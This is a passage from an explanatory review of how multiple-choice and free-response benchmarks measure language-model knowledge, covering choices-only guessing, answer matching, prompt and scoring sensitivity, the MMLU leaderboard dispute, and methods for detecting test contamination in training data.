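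The researchers argue that a model that succeeds in this way is using the knowledge the test is supposed to measure. Someone who sees the names of four drugs and realises only one treats malaria probably knows some pharmacology. By this argument, a high choices-only score is not in itself evidence of a bad test or an ignorant model. In their later BenchMarker audit, models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA from the options alone, but only 6% remained after Balepur and colleagues set aside the items where the models had also inferred the right question. On MMLU, 9% remained.

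A model may also be able to reconstruct a question from its answer options because it remembers the question. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked models to do this with medical exam questions, and the best two reconstructed about a quarter of them. Those two models also scored highest on the exams, so the result could reflect either memory or skill. But every model gave most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct.

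A model can sometimes use its knowledge of the law to choose the right option without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 questions from the exam for Ukrainian judges. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the answer is to carry out "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option reads "various everyday transactions", which is not a phrase in the Civil Code. A model that has read the code can recognise the genuine phrase without knowing that the question is about children. Its answer would show some knowledge of Ukrainian law, but not that it knows what a child under 14 may do.

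Ovcharov also tried removing the questions that could be guessed from their options. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the options of each question in eight random orders and removed every question it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, with the question hidden, GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. Most of the 18 models he tested scored close to what their preference for certain letters would produce. He found no sign that the leading models were recalling the exam. Removing the questions one model can guess therefore doesn't protect a test against guessing by a stronger model. How well models guess also depends on how the options are written. In a set of law questions with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the hidden question, accuracy fell to chance.

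Other experiments suggest that some clues take much less knowledge to use. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. It got 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Without this training, the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro. So the extra options in MMLU-Pro made blind guessing harder but also introduced patterns that a model can learn. In one chemistry question, for example, the right answer is "0" and the nine wrong ones all carry the unit J/K.

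A model's ability to guess answers from the options alone doesn't prove that it does so when it can also see the question, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge. Choices-only success can also reflect knowledge, since a model must know something about a subject to reconstruct a question from four options. But people who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a tax rule don't supply four options, one of which is correct. General knowledge includes being able to state a fact without that help, and the direct way to test this is to remove the options.

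### Questions without options

In free response, the model is given only the question and writes its own answer. Chandak and colleagues graded these answers much as Humanity's Last Exam does, using a second model to compare each one with the correct option from the original test. They call this answer matching. The second model only has to recognise when two answers mean the same thing, which doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

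To measure how well a grader agrees with the truth, they used a statistic called Scott's π:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of responses on which the two gradings agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Raw agreement can make a grader look accurate even if it accepts every response. If 70% of responses are correct, such a grader is right 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18.

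The first test of the method used competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A small matching model, with 1.7 billion parameters, reached a π of 0.97. The much larger DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge responses without one. Multiple-choice scoring of the same problems reached only 0.26, and 85% of its errors came from giving credit for problems that the tested model could not solve without the options.

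For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the comparison required human grading, so two of the researchers graded about 1,600 responses from four models, using web searches and calculators. They kept only questions that both considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these questions, recent matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice results agreed with the human grading much less.

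Without answer options, scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% across the 17 models compared, and the best models scored 60%. The rankings also changed. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond and Gemma 3 27B fell on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that the models that rose are ones companies tune for conversation, where users don't supply answer options. With 126 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of more than four points, so small rank changes on GPQA Diamond mean little, but some changes were statistically significant. Removing questions with giveaway options had not changed the ranking in the BenchMarker audit, but the models still chose from options on every remaining question, so that audit could not detect a difference between choosing and recalling an answer.

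Converting a multiple-choice exam to free response makes it better at showing whether a model can produce an answer, but narrows the range of subjects it covers. Many exam questions, such as "Which of the following is a body cavity?", make sense only with their answer options, and filtering out unsuitable questions removed more than half of those Chandak and colleagues started with. Law, history and psychology lost the most, because fewer of their questions have one precise answer.

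Work from 2026 finds similar drops in newer models. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 12 models on 2,576 medical exam questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without. Every model lost at least about 24 points. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), removing the options from GPQA Diamond questions lowered the average score of 11 models from 66% to 51%, and the top score from 91% to 77%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports an average gap between multiple-choice and free-response scores on news questions of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the weaker GPT-4o mini. That comparison used whichever of three graders gave the highest free-response score, so it probably understates the gap.

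### Mistakes by the grader

A free-response score can be too low because the grader is too strict. The simplest grader accepts a response only if it is identical to the reference answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), this rule rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. The model's true accuracy over all 141 answers was 82%, but its measured accuracy would be 48%. The grader would account for the entire 34-point drop, which is larger than the one on the medical exams. A looser rule rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

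Language models are generally much better graders, but they can give different verdicts on the same answer in different runs. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) found that long, vague or self-contradictory responses did not generally earn extra points, but one small grading model was far too generous, even to ordinary responses. For the medical exams, Nananukul and Kejriwal used Claude Sonnet 5 as the grader, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts checked. Grading errors at that rate cannot explain a drop of 31 points. Unsuitable questions could explain some of it, because the researchers asked all 2,576 questions without answer options, including any that depend on them.

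### How much of the gap is luck

Some drop is inevitable, since a model without options can no longer guess a letter. The standard correction for guessing, known share = (score − 0.25) / 0.75 with four options, treats every answer as either known or a blind pick. It turns a score of 62.5% into a known share of 50%, with the other 12.5 points put down to luck. (Exams that subtract a third of a mark for each wrong answer use the same arithmetic.)

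Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, built their measure of exploitation on this idea. If M is a model's accuracy with c options and F is its accuracy without them, exploitation is

E = (M − 1/c) − F × (c − 1)/c.

When E is zero, blind guessing explains the whole gap, and solving for F gives the correction above. When E is positive, the options helped in some other way.

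The correction can be tested on the experiments that measured both formats:

| Test | With options | Predicted without options | Measured without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, average of 12 models | 82.3% | 76.4% | 50.9% |
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | 66% | 55% | 51% |
| GPQA Diamond, top score | 91% | 88% | 77% |

Guessing accounts for most of the average drop on GPQA Diamond but only a small part of the drop in the top score or on the medical exams. Guessing better explains the differences between models. On the medical exams, each company's larger model led its smaller one by an average of 10.1 points with options. Guessing shrinks every difference to three quarters of its size, so the lead without options should be 10.1 / 0.75, or about 13.5 points. The actual lead was 13.4. Multiple choice therefore made the smaller models look closer to the larger ones than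 they were.

The correction gets the overall level of knowledge wrong partly because models rarely guess blindly. Suppose a model knows 25% of the answers and can rule out two wrong options on every other question. It gets half of those right, for a score of 25% + 37.5% = 62.5%, the same as before. The corrected figure is still 50%, twice what the model knows. In effect, the correction counts a question narrowed to two options as a third of a known answer, and one narrowed to three as a ninth.

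The correction can also underestimate what a model knows. A model that knows 62.5% of the answers and picks a tempting wrong option on all the rest also scores 62.5%, and the correction lowers that score even though none of it came from guessing. Even in this simplified picture, a model that scores 62.5% could know anywhere from 25% to 62.5% of the answers.

Evidence from calculation problems suggests that strong models gain more from the options than lucky guesses. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) compared corrected multiple-choice scores with models' computed answers to the same problems. The multiple-choice scores were still 12 to 27 points higher, even though the comparison excluded faulty keys and accepted computed answers within 20% of the right value. A model can calculate badly and still choose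 the nearest option, or test each option to see which fits.

Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, Raman and colleagues found that multiple choice remained a good guide to free-response performance when models had to finish reasoning before receiving the options. Large models that could reason with the options available tended to do significantly better than in free response. Most current tests of reasoning models provide the options before the reasoning starts.

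Asking about each option separately measures partial knowledge more directly. Balepur and colleagues did this in 2024 with a scoring rule from educational testing. A model earns a full point for accepting only the right option, half a point if it also accepts one wrong option, and a third if it also accepts two. It earns nothing for accepting only wrong options, and a quarter of a point, the average score for a blind guess, for rejecting all four. The number of options a model accepts shows how far it narrowed the choice, which the usual score of one or zero doesn't show.

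## Changes of wording, order and scoring code

Removing the answer options makes the task harder for a model. Other experiments keep the task and the facts the same and change only punctuation such as a colon, the order of the options, the wording of the instructions, or the program that reads the answer. These changes don't affect what a model knows, so if the score changes, part of it reflects something other than knowledge.

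The best-known experiments date from 2023 and early 2024, and companies have long since replaced the models tested. Later work has also disputed what these experiments measured.

### Punctuation and layout

Every benchmark puts its questions into a prompt template, which is the fixed wording and layout around each question. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They used 53 tasks in which a model chooses from a list or sorts texts into categories, and for each task they randomly generated ten layouts that a researcher might plausibly pick. The layouts differed in the capitalization of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after the labels, spacing, line breaks and list numbering. They then calculated the spread, which is a model's accuracy in its best layout minus its accuracy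 in its worst.

The median spread in accuracy between prompt formats was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points with every version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open model, whether the prompt contained one worked example or five. In one task, a Llama 2 model had to identify which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. It scored 4.3% when the labels read "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% without the colons. Blind guessing would get about 25%, so the colons must have pushed the model towards wrong categories. In another task, deleting the space after each label raised accuracy from 41.8% to 61.6%.

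Some of the spread is luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 1,000 questions right and answers independently in each layout. Its best score across ten layouts would be about five points higher than its worst, even if layout had no effect. A median spread of 7.5 points is therefore less striking, but luck cannot explain spreads of 20 or 70 points.

Layout also changed which model came out ahead. Sclar and colleagues compared the Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When one model led by at least two points in one layout, the other led by at least two points in a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. A researcher who tried only one layout could therefore have published a significant result favoring either model. The significance test estimates whether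 the same model would win on other questions, but not whether it would win in other layouts.

Choosing one layout for every model would not solve this, because layouts that suited one model often did not suit another. The researchers also found no simple way to reach a better layout. When they changed one detail and then a second, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as often as it would if the three scores came in random order.

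### The order and labels of the options

Researchers can also move the right answer in a multiple-choice test, for example from B to D. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that such moves changed models' answers. A model might favour the option labelled A or the option listed first. The same option is usually both, but relabelling the options D, C, B, A without moving them separates the two effects. The main cause was a preference for certain letters. The effect of position was less regular and depended on the model and the task.

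The researchers' correction, PriDe, estimates how much probability a model gives each letter regardless of the option's content, then removes that preference from its answers. Suppose a model gives A 40% and C 35% on one question, but tends to give A 35% and C 20% across questions. Dividing each figure by the usual one gives 1.14 for A and 1.75 for C, so the corrected answer is C.

A model's preference for one answer letter affects individual answers more than the total score. If A is the right answer to a quarter of the questions, a model that picks A whenever it lacks the relevant knowledge still gets about a quarter of those questions right, the same as guessing at random. The preference lowers the score when it overrides partial knowledge. A model that is nearly certain of an answer will pick it under any letter, so shuffling the options should matter less for models with more knowledge.

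Shuffling the answer options can still rearrange a ranking of similar models. In *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024), Alzahrani and colleagues ranked 11 models on MMLU and then altered the test. Shuffling the options moved the small model Yi-6B by five places and Llama 2 13B Chat by four. Yi-6B also fell from third place to seventh or eighth when the researchers replaced the option letters with rare symbols or used a fill-in-the-blank format. Other models of about the same size, including Mistral 7B, never moved more than two places. Changes in rank can exaggerate the problem, because a model with close rivals can drop several places by losing only a point or two.

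These studies mostly took a model's answer from the probabilities it gave the answer letters, not from the text it would have written. *Look at the Text* (2024) pointed out that nobody knew whether written answers were equally unstable. It compared the two kinds of answer in models trained to follow instructions and concluded that these models were more robust than the earlier work had suggested.

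### Reworded instructions and questions

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examined how the wording of instructions affects scores. Most benchmarks come with one instruction per task, such as "Choose the correct answer". The researchers wrote many paraphrases of each instruction and collected 6.5 million results from 20 models on 39 tasks. Different paraphrases led to very different scores and to different rankings of the models.

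*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) changed the wording of benchmark questions, replacing words with synonyms in one experiment and changing sentence structure in another. Synonyms did more harm, lowering the scores of nearly all models by a statistically significant amount, most noticeably on MMLU. Some of that drop may come from changes in the questions' meaning, because a synonym for a legal or medical term is often inexact. Some may come from models having memorised the original wording, which is why researchers also use paraphrase to look for memorised questions.

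The ranking on MMLU hardly changed, however. The study measured this with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With synonyms, τ for MMLU was 0.98, so about 99% of pairs of models kept their order, while rankings on more complex tasks shifted much more. The MMLU result is reassuring for anyone who uses the benchmark to compare models. It is compatible with the moves of four and five places in 2024, because a list that includes very strong and very weak models will keep its order more easily than a list of 11 models with similar scores. It is less reassuring for someone who reads a score of 90% as the share of facts a model knows, because that share should not depend on synonyms.

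### Three programs that scored MMLU

In 2023 a dispute over MMLU showed that the same model could get different scores on the same questions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the software. Meta had adapted code from MMLU's makers, while the leaderboard used the Evaluation Harness, a program from the non-profit EleutherAI. A third program came from HELM, a Stanford project for testing language models.

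All three programs gave the model five worked examples and then the question. Their prompts differed slightly, because the Harness left out the line announcing the subject and put "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed more in how they turned probabilities into an answer.

Suppose the right option is "C. The second pharyngeal arch". The model's most probable next word is "Zygote", which isn't an option, but C is the most probable of the four letters.

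The original code looks only at the four letters, so the model gets the point.

HELM's code has the model write its most probable next token and compares that token with the correct letter. A model that writes a word such as "Zygote" instead of a letter gets no credit for the question.

The Harness, in the version of January 2023, calculated how probable the model found each complete option, including both the letter and the text after it. The probability of a piece of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what comes before. Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the products become too small to handle:

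log P(option) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The option with the highest total log probability is taken as the model's answer, which can favour short options. An option with three tokens at a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of 0.125, while one with six tokens at 0.6 each has only 0.047, even though each of its tokens is more likely. Dividing the sum of the logarithms by the number of tokens reverses the result, and a programmer has to decide whether to do this.

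Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
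| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

LLaMA 65B lost almost 15 points under the Harness and fell from first place to second, behind Falcon 40B. The standard error with over 14,000 questions is less than half a point, far too small to explain the drop. Scores from the original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, so answers like "Zygote" must have been rare, at least after five examples had shown the models the answer format.

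The weakest models scored higher under the Harness. Falcon 7B did no better than chance when it had to pick a letter, but scored 35% when the program compared whole options. It may have learned some answers but been unable to match them to letters. The wording of the right options may also have made them more probable regardless of the question, as in the choices-only tests. The table can't confirm either explanation, and the prompts also differed, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gain.

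Volunteers soon rewrote the Harness to work like the original code, and its scores then matched, but this fixed only one leaderboard. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticized developers for still reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts, which made the scores hard to compare, and cited Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra as an example. The Stanford group used one standard prompt format for its own results and published every raw prompt and prediction so that others could check what produced each score.

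### How much of the instability comes from the scoring

If scoring code can move a model's score by 15 points, it may also cause some of the sensitivity to layout and wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that it causes most of that sensitivity. A model may know the answer and be about to write it, but in a form the scorer doesn't expect. For example, if a template ends by asking for the answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", the natural next word is "I". A scorer that looks for an option letter at that point compares four probabilities that are all close to zero. Other templates number the options 1 to 4, which causes trouble for a scorer that expects letters.

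The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Where they could, they scored the answers both the traditional way, which for multiple choice means comparing probabilities, and by a form of answer matching, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

On ARC, the set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under traditional scoring, depending on the template. Its lowest score is exactly what random letters would earn. With a model as judge, it averaged 90%, and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores. That is impossible with 12 templates and so small a standard deviation, so it's probably a misprint for 1.7.)

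Rankings also became steadier. The researchers compared the rankings from each pair of templates, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For the four open models on ARC, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Several further checks support their argument. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional scorer already recognises equivalent expressions, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. A carefully written program can therefore score answers reliably. Older models showed the same pattern as newer ones. The chat version of Llama 2 7B averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 14 points under traditional scoring, and 56% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points under the judge. The apparent gain in stability between 2023 and 2025 therefore need not mean that models improved. When three students graded answers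 from all six benchmarks by hand, their majority verdicts agreed closely with the judge's.

This is a strong objection to the early experiments. Sclar and colleagues scored Llama 2 by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, and scored GPT-3.5 by checking whether its output began with the expected words. Hua and colleagues criticise both kinds of scoring. But they did not repeat the 53 tasks with a judge, and all their models had been trained to follow instructions, unlike most of those in the earlier study. It is still unknown how much of the 7.5-point spread would remain with better scoring.

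The reply is also weaker on GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the multiple-choice tests. For the same four open models, the average correlation between rankings rises from 0.15 to 0.50 with the judge. The judge's higher figure of 0.90 covers all seven models, so it is not directly comparable with 0.15. Swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers this correlation only to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means that models with similar abilities still changed places often.

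The students checked 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the model was either right all 12 times or wrong all 12 times. On GPQA Diamond, that held for only 52%. A model's average can stay nearly constant when the template changes because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Someone comparing two models can mostly ignore this, but for a person asking a single question, the phrasing may well decide whether the answer is right.

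### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Humanity's First Exam directly measures consistency on individual questions. Google DeepMind released it in November 2026 with results for 18 models. Its questions are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic.

The top five models averaged 85.8% on whole families, but how bad that is depends on the scoring rule. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a model must be right on four attempts at each of a family's four prompts, which makes 16 correct answers. The researchers drew six answers per prompt, which lets them estimate how often four would all be right.

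If a model answered correctly 97% of the time, roughly the level of the top five, and its errors fell at random, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The measured rate was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single attempts right. With random errors it would have passed 70% of families, but it passed 92.4%. The leading models are therefore much more consistent than their error rates suggest, because their errors cluster in a few families. Astra failed only 7.6% of families, so it must have got roughly 29% of the answers in those families wrong and nearly everything else right.

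The results are close to what four independent chances of error would give: 89% for a model at 97%, and 91.5% for Astra. This would fit a pattern in which repeating the same prompt usually produced the same result, while each variant carried a new risk of error. The headline numbers aren't enough to confirm this, because other patterns of error would produce the same totals. Kelly and colleagues also report that all five leading models could solve every family within four tries, so the failures were not due to a complete inability to do the task.

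Below the top five, the drop is larger. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Astra on HLE-Diamond, passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%. Models evidently rank differently when judged by the hardest questions they can answer than when judged by how dependably they answer easy ones.

The exam's makers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in such a capable model. The error rate on questions chosen this way is a poor estimate of the error rate on easy questions in general, which must be lower.

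People also make mistakes on these questions. At least three of four human raters got each seed right, but they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. No published figure shows how often a person would get all 16 answers right. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would do so 21% of the time, but people's errors probably cluster too.

In Humanity's First Exam, mistakes of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, including 31% for misjudging position, direction or a path and 23% for miscounting objects. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 228 of the 544 prompts (42%) contain only text. Those prompts can account for at most 27% of the errors. They mostly involve following rules, doing simple arithmetic or obeying instructions, and hardly any ask for a fact. An equivalent exam for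 general knowledge would ask about the same fact in four different ways, several times each.

### Reporting a range of scores

Most researchers who found large effects of wording recommend testing a model with many templates and reporting the distribution of scores. Mizrahi and colleagues propose different measures for different uses. A company that builds a product around one fixed prompt can search for the best wording, so it cares about the highest scores. Someone choosing between models for general use would look at the average. For a sensitive application, the lowest scores matter, since users will sometimes phrase things in the way that works worst.

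Running MMLU with 12 templates takes about 168,500 answers instead of 14,042, and using a model as judge adds the same number of gradings. Sclar's team found a way to estimate the range of scores with fewer answers. Their program tries layouts on small batches of questions and gives more questions to those that look best, then searches in the same way for the worst. With 320 layouts and 51,200 answers, its estimate came within one point of the true gap between the best and worst scores, compared with four points when the answers were divided evenly among the layouts. For GPT-3.5, a search of this kind cost under $10 per task in 2023. Models that write long reasoning before they answer would cost more per question.

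Whether it is worth averaging over several templates depends on the scoring. If scores vary across templates with a standard deviation of half a point, as Gemma's did under the judge, one template is enough for most purposes. Llama 2's scores had a standard deviation of 14 points under traditional scoring. With that much variation, even an average over 12 templates has a standard error of about four points, and fixing the scorer would help far more than adding templates.

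A test-maker who wants only the average score across templates can get it without extra model runs by giving each question a randomly chosen template. On MMLU, that leaves about 1,170 questions per template, enough to detect a template that lowers scores by five points or more.

Checking that a model answers consistently, as Humanity's First Exam does, takes much more work. Asking a model four versions of every MMLU question, four times each, would take about 225,000 answers. Somebody would also have to write some 42,000 new versions and check that each has the same correct answer as the original.

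## Searches for test questions in training data and in models' memory

Models may score lower on reworded MMLU questions partly because their training data included the original wording. Someone who has seen an exam in advance can earn marks without knowing the subject. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data to check whether it contains the test. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) found that none of the developers of the top ten models on one leaderboard had disclosed the pretraining text.

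Researchers can search public training data for a benchmark's questions. If the data isn't public, they have to test the model for signs that it has memorized the questions.

### How test questions reach training data

Benchmark makers publish their questions and answer keys so that others can run the test, and the programs that collect web pages for training may collect these files too. Questions also spread individually. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions among the ways test questions get into training data. They also list deliberate training on test questions by developers who want to raise their scores.

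Some questions are older than the benchmark that contains them. A model could have learned MMLU's practice-exam questions from the original web pages even if its developer had removed every copy of MMLU from the training data. Something similar happened with GPT-3 and PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks. PIQA came out after OpenAI had assembled GPT-3's training data, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the data included some of the web pages PIQA's writers had used.

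Test questions can also enter the training data after pretraining, when developers train a model on collections of questions and good answers. Some of those collections contain benchmark questions or close imitations of them.

Translated test questions are harder to spot in training data. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) trained four small open models on Arabic versions of MMLU's test questions, which a search for the English wording would not have found. All four models then scored higher on the English test, with Mistral 7B rising from 57.7% to 69.0%.

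### Matching runs of words

The simplest way to search open training data is to look for strings of words from the test. GPT-3's developers flagged a test item if any 13 consecutive words in it also appeared in the training data. They flagged shorter items only if the whole item appeared there.

One MMLU question reads "Which is not a nonstate actor that poses a threat to the United States?" A search for shared runs of 13 words would find this 14-word question if a study site had copied it exactly. But if the site had written "threatens" instead of "poses a threat to", the longest shared run would be seven words and the search would miss it, even though a model could learn the answer from either version.

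OpenAI had meant to delete text that matched benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The researchers instead compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on the items that their matching rule hadn't flagged. The rule flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed when the flagged items were left out.

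Many of the matches were false alarms. The rule flagged over 90% of the items in three reading tests, including the second version of SQuAD. In every match the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the question and its answer. Training on the passage gives a model background knowledge, which is different from memorising the answers.

Meta used a finer measure for its own model in *Llama 2* (2023). A token counts as matched if it belongs to a long run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, allowing up to four mismatches. The reported MMLU results use runs of at least 50 tokens.

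| MMLU items | Number | Score of Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14,042 | 68.9% |
| At least 80% of tokens matched | 1,536 | 78.2% |
| Less than 80% matched | 12,506 | 67.7% |
| Less than 20% matched | 11,862 | 68.0% |

About 11% of MMLU (1,536 items) was in the training data almost word for word. The effect on the overall score looks small. If the model had done no better on those items than on the others, it would have scored 67.7% instead of 68.9%.

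Even that difference of 1.2 points may not come from memorisation, because the copied items may be easier. GPT-3 scored three points lower on the unflagged items in PIQA, but so did a model 25 times smaller, which had much less capacity to memorise. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the copied items were easier but could not prove it. If copied items were instead harder than the rest, the comparison could hide a real gain from memorisation.

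*CLEAN-EVAL* (2023) misread one of Meta's figures for Llama 2, giving 94.4% as the degree of contamination in MMLU as a whole. That figure is the average share of tokens matched within the items Meta found heavily matched, which made up less than an eighth of the benchmark.

Other searches also mostly found that verbatim copies had little effect on MMLU scores. *DataComp-LM* (2024) applied Meta's rule to an open training set and found similar scores with and without the matched items. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched for six multiple-choice tests using Bing and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found between 1% and 47% of each test's items. Models did significantly better on the contaminated items in ARC and HellaSwag, but not on those in MMLU. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large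 Language Models* (2024), the developers of PaLM and GPT-4 also reported small effects, although developers have an interest in that result. All these searches match wording, so they can't show how paraphrased copies affected the scores.

### The same question in other words

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, searched by hand for paraphrases in TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a similar collection, WebQuestions. The makers of each collection had randomly divided its questions into a training set and a test set, with no exact duplicates between them. The researchers took 1,000 test questions from each collection, and for each one, annotators looked through up to 50 training questions with similar answers. Between 27.5% and 33.6% of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set with the same answer.

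Most of these pairs differed by only a word or two, as in "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Others shared almost no wording. One test question was "who led the conquest of the incas in south america", and its counterpart in the training set was "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru". The answer to both is Francisco Pizarro, but they never share more than one word in a row, so a matching rule loose enough to catch this pair would flag almost any English sentence.

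Lewis and colleagues then compared how well several systems answered each kind of question in Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training set | New question, familiar answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 36.6% | 77.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| BART | 26.5% | 67.6% | 10.2% | 0.8% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4% | 71.3% | 48.3% | 34.5% |
| Copying the nearest answer | 26.7% | 69.4% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

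T5-11B and BART are language models that answer from memory, while Fusion-in-Decoder first looks up passages in Wikipedia. The program in the last row finds the training question most similar to the test question and gives that question's answer. It did as well as BART overall, though it could only give answers that were in the training set. Roughly 25 of T5-11B's 36.6 points came from questions with a paraphrase in the training set.

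Memorisation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the "new answer" group also contains more obscure facts. Countries and famous people are common answers, so they seldom end up in that group. These systems were trained specifically on tens of thousands of questions from the same collection, whereas a modern language model's training data might include a paraphrase of an MMLU question once among trillions of tokens, so its score may not depend on paraphrases as much.

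Paraphrases of test questions appear in pretraining text. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, took 100 items from seven benchmarks and used a search engine to find the closest passages in two open training sets. Volunteers compared the meaning of each item with that of its passages and judged 23 items contaminated. Researchers have since searched the open training data of the Olmo 3 models for semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test item but different wording.

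### Asking a model for a missing option

Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4's training data, so Deng and colleagues also devised a test that needs only access to the model. They give the model a multiple-choice question with one wrong option hidden, tell it which option is correct, and ask it to fill in the hidden one. A model can work out a correct answer from knowledge of the subject, but there are usually many possible wrong answers, so a model that reproduces the hidden option word for word may well have seen the question before.

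Some options are easy to guess, so the researchers first removed items with yes-or-no answers, mathematical symbols or two very similar options. On the remaining MMLU items, ChatGPT reproduced 52% of the hidden options exactly and GPT-4 reproduced 57%. Both reproduced only 1% on OpenbookQA, a science test. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, it reproduced nearly 100%, so contamination does raise the share of options a model reproduces.

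In the paper's example of a success, ChatGPT correctly filled in the hidden option "Drug traffickers" in the question about nonstate actors, whose correct answer is China. This example isn't very convincing, because anyone listing nonstate threats to the United States might think of drug traffickers. Success on half of all the items is much harder to explain as guessing, but the experiment didn't measure how often the models would guess right on questions they could not have seen.

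*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) came closer to such a comparison by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on three older benchmarks, including part of MMLU-Pro. This supports the method, although the new questions' options may also have been less predictable.

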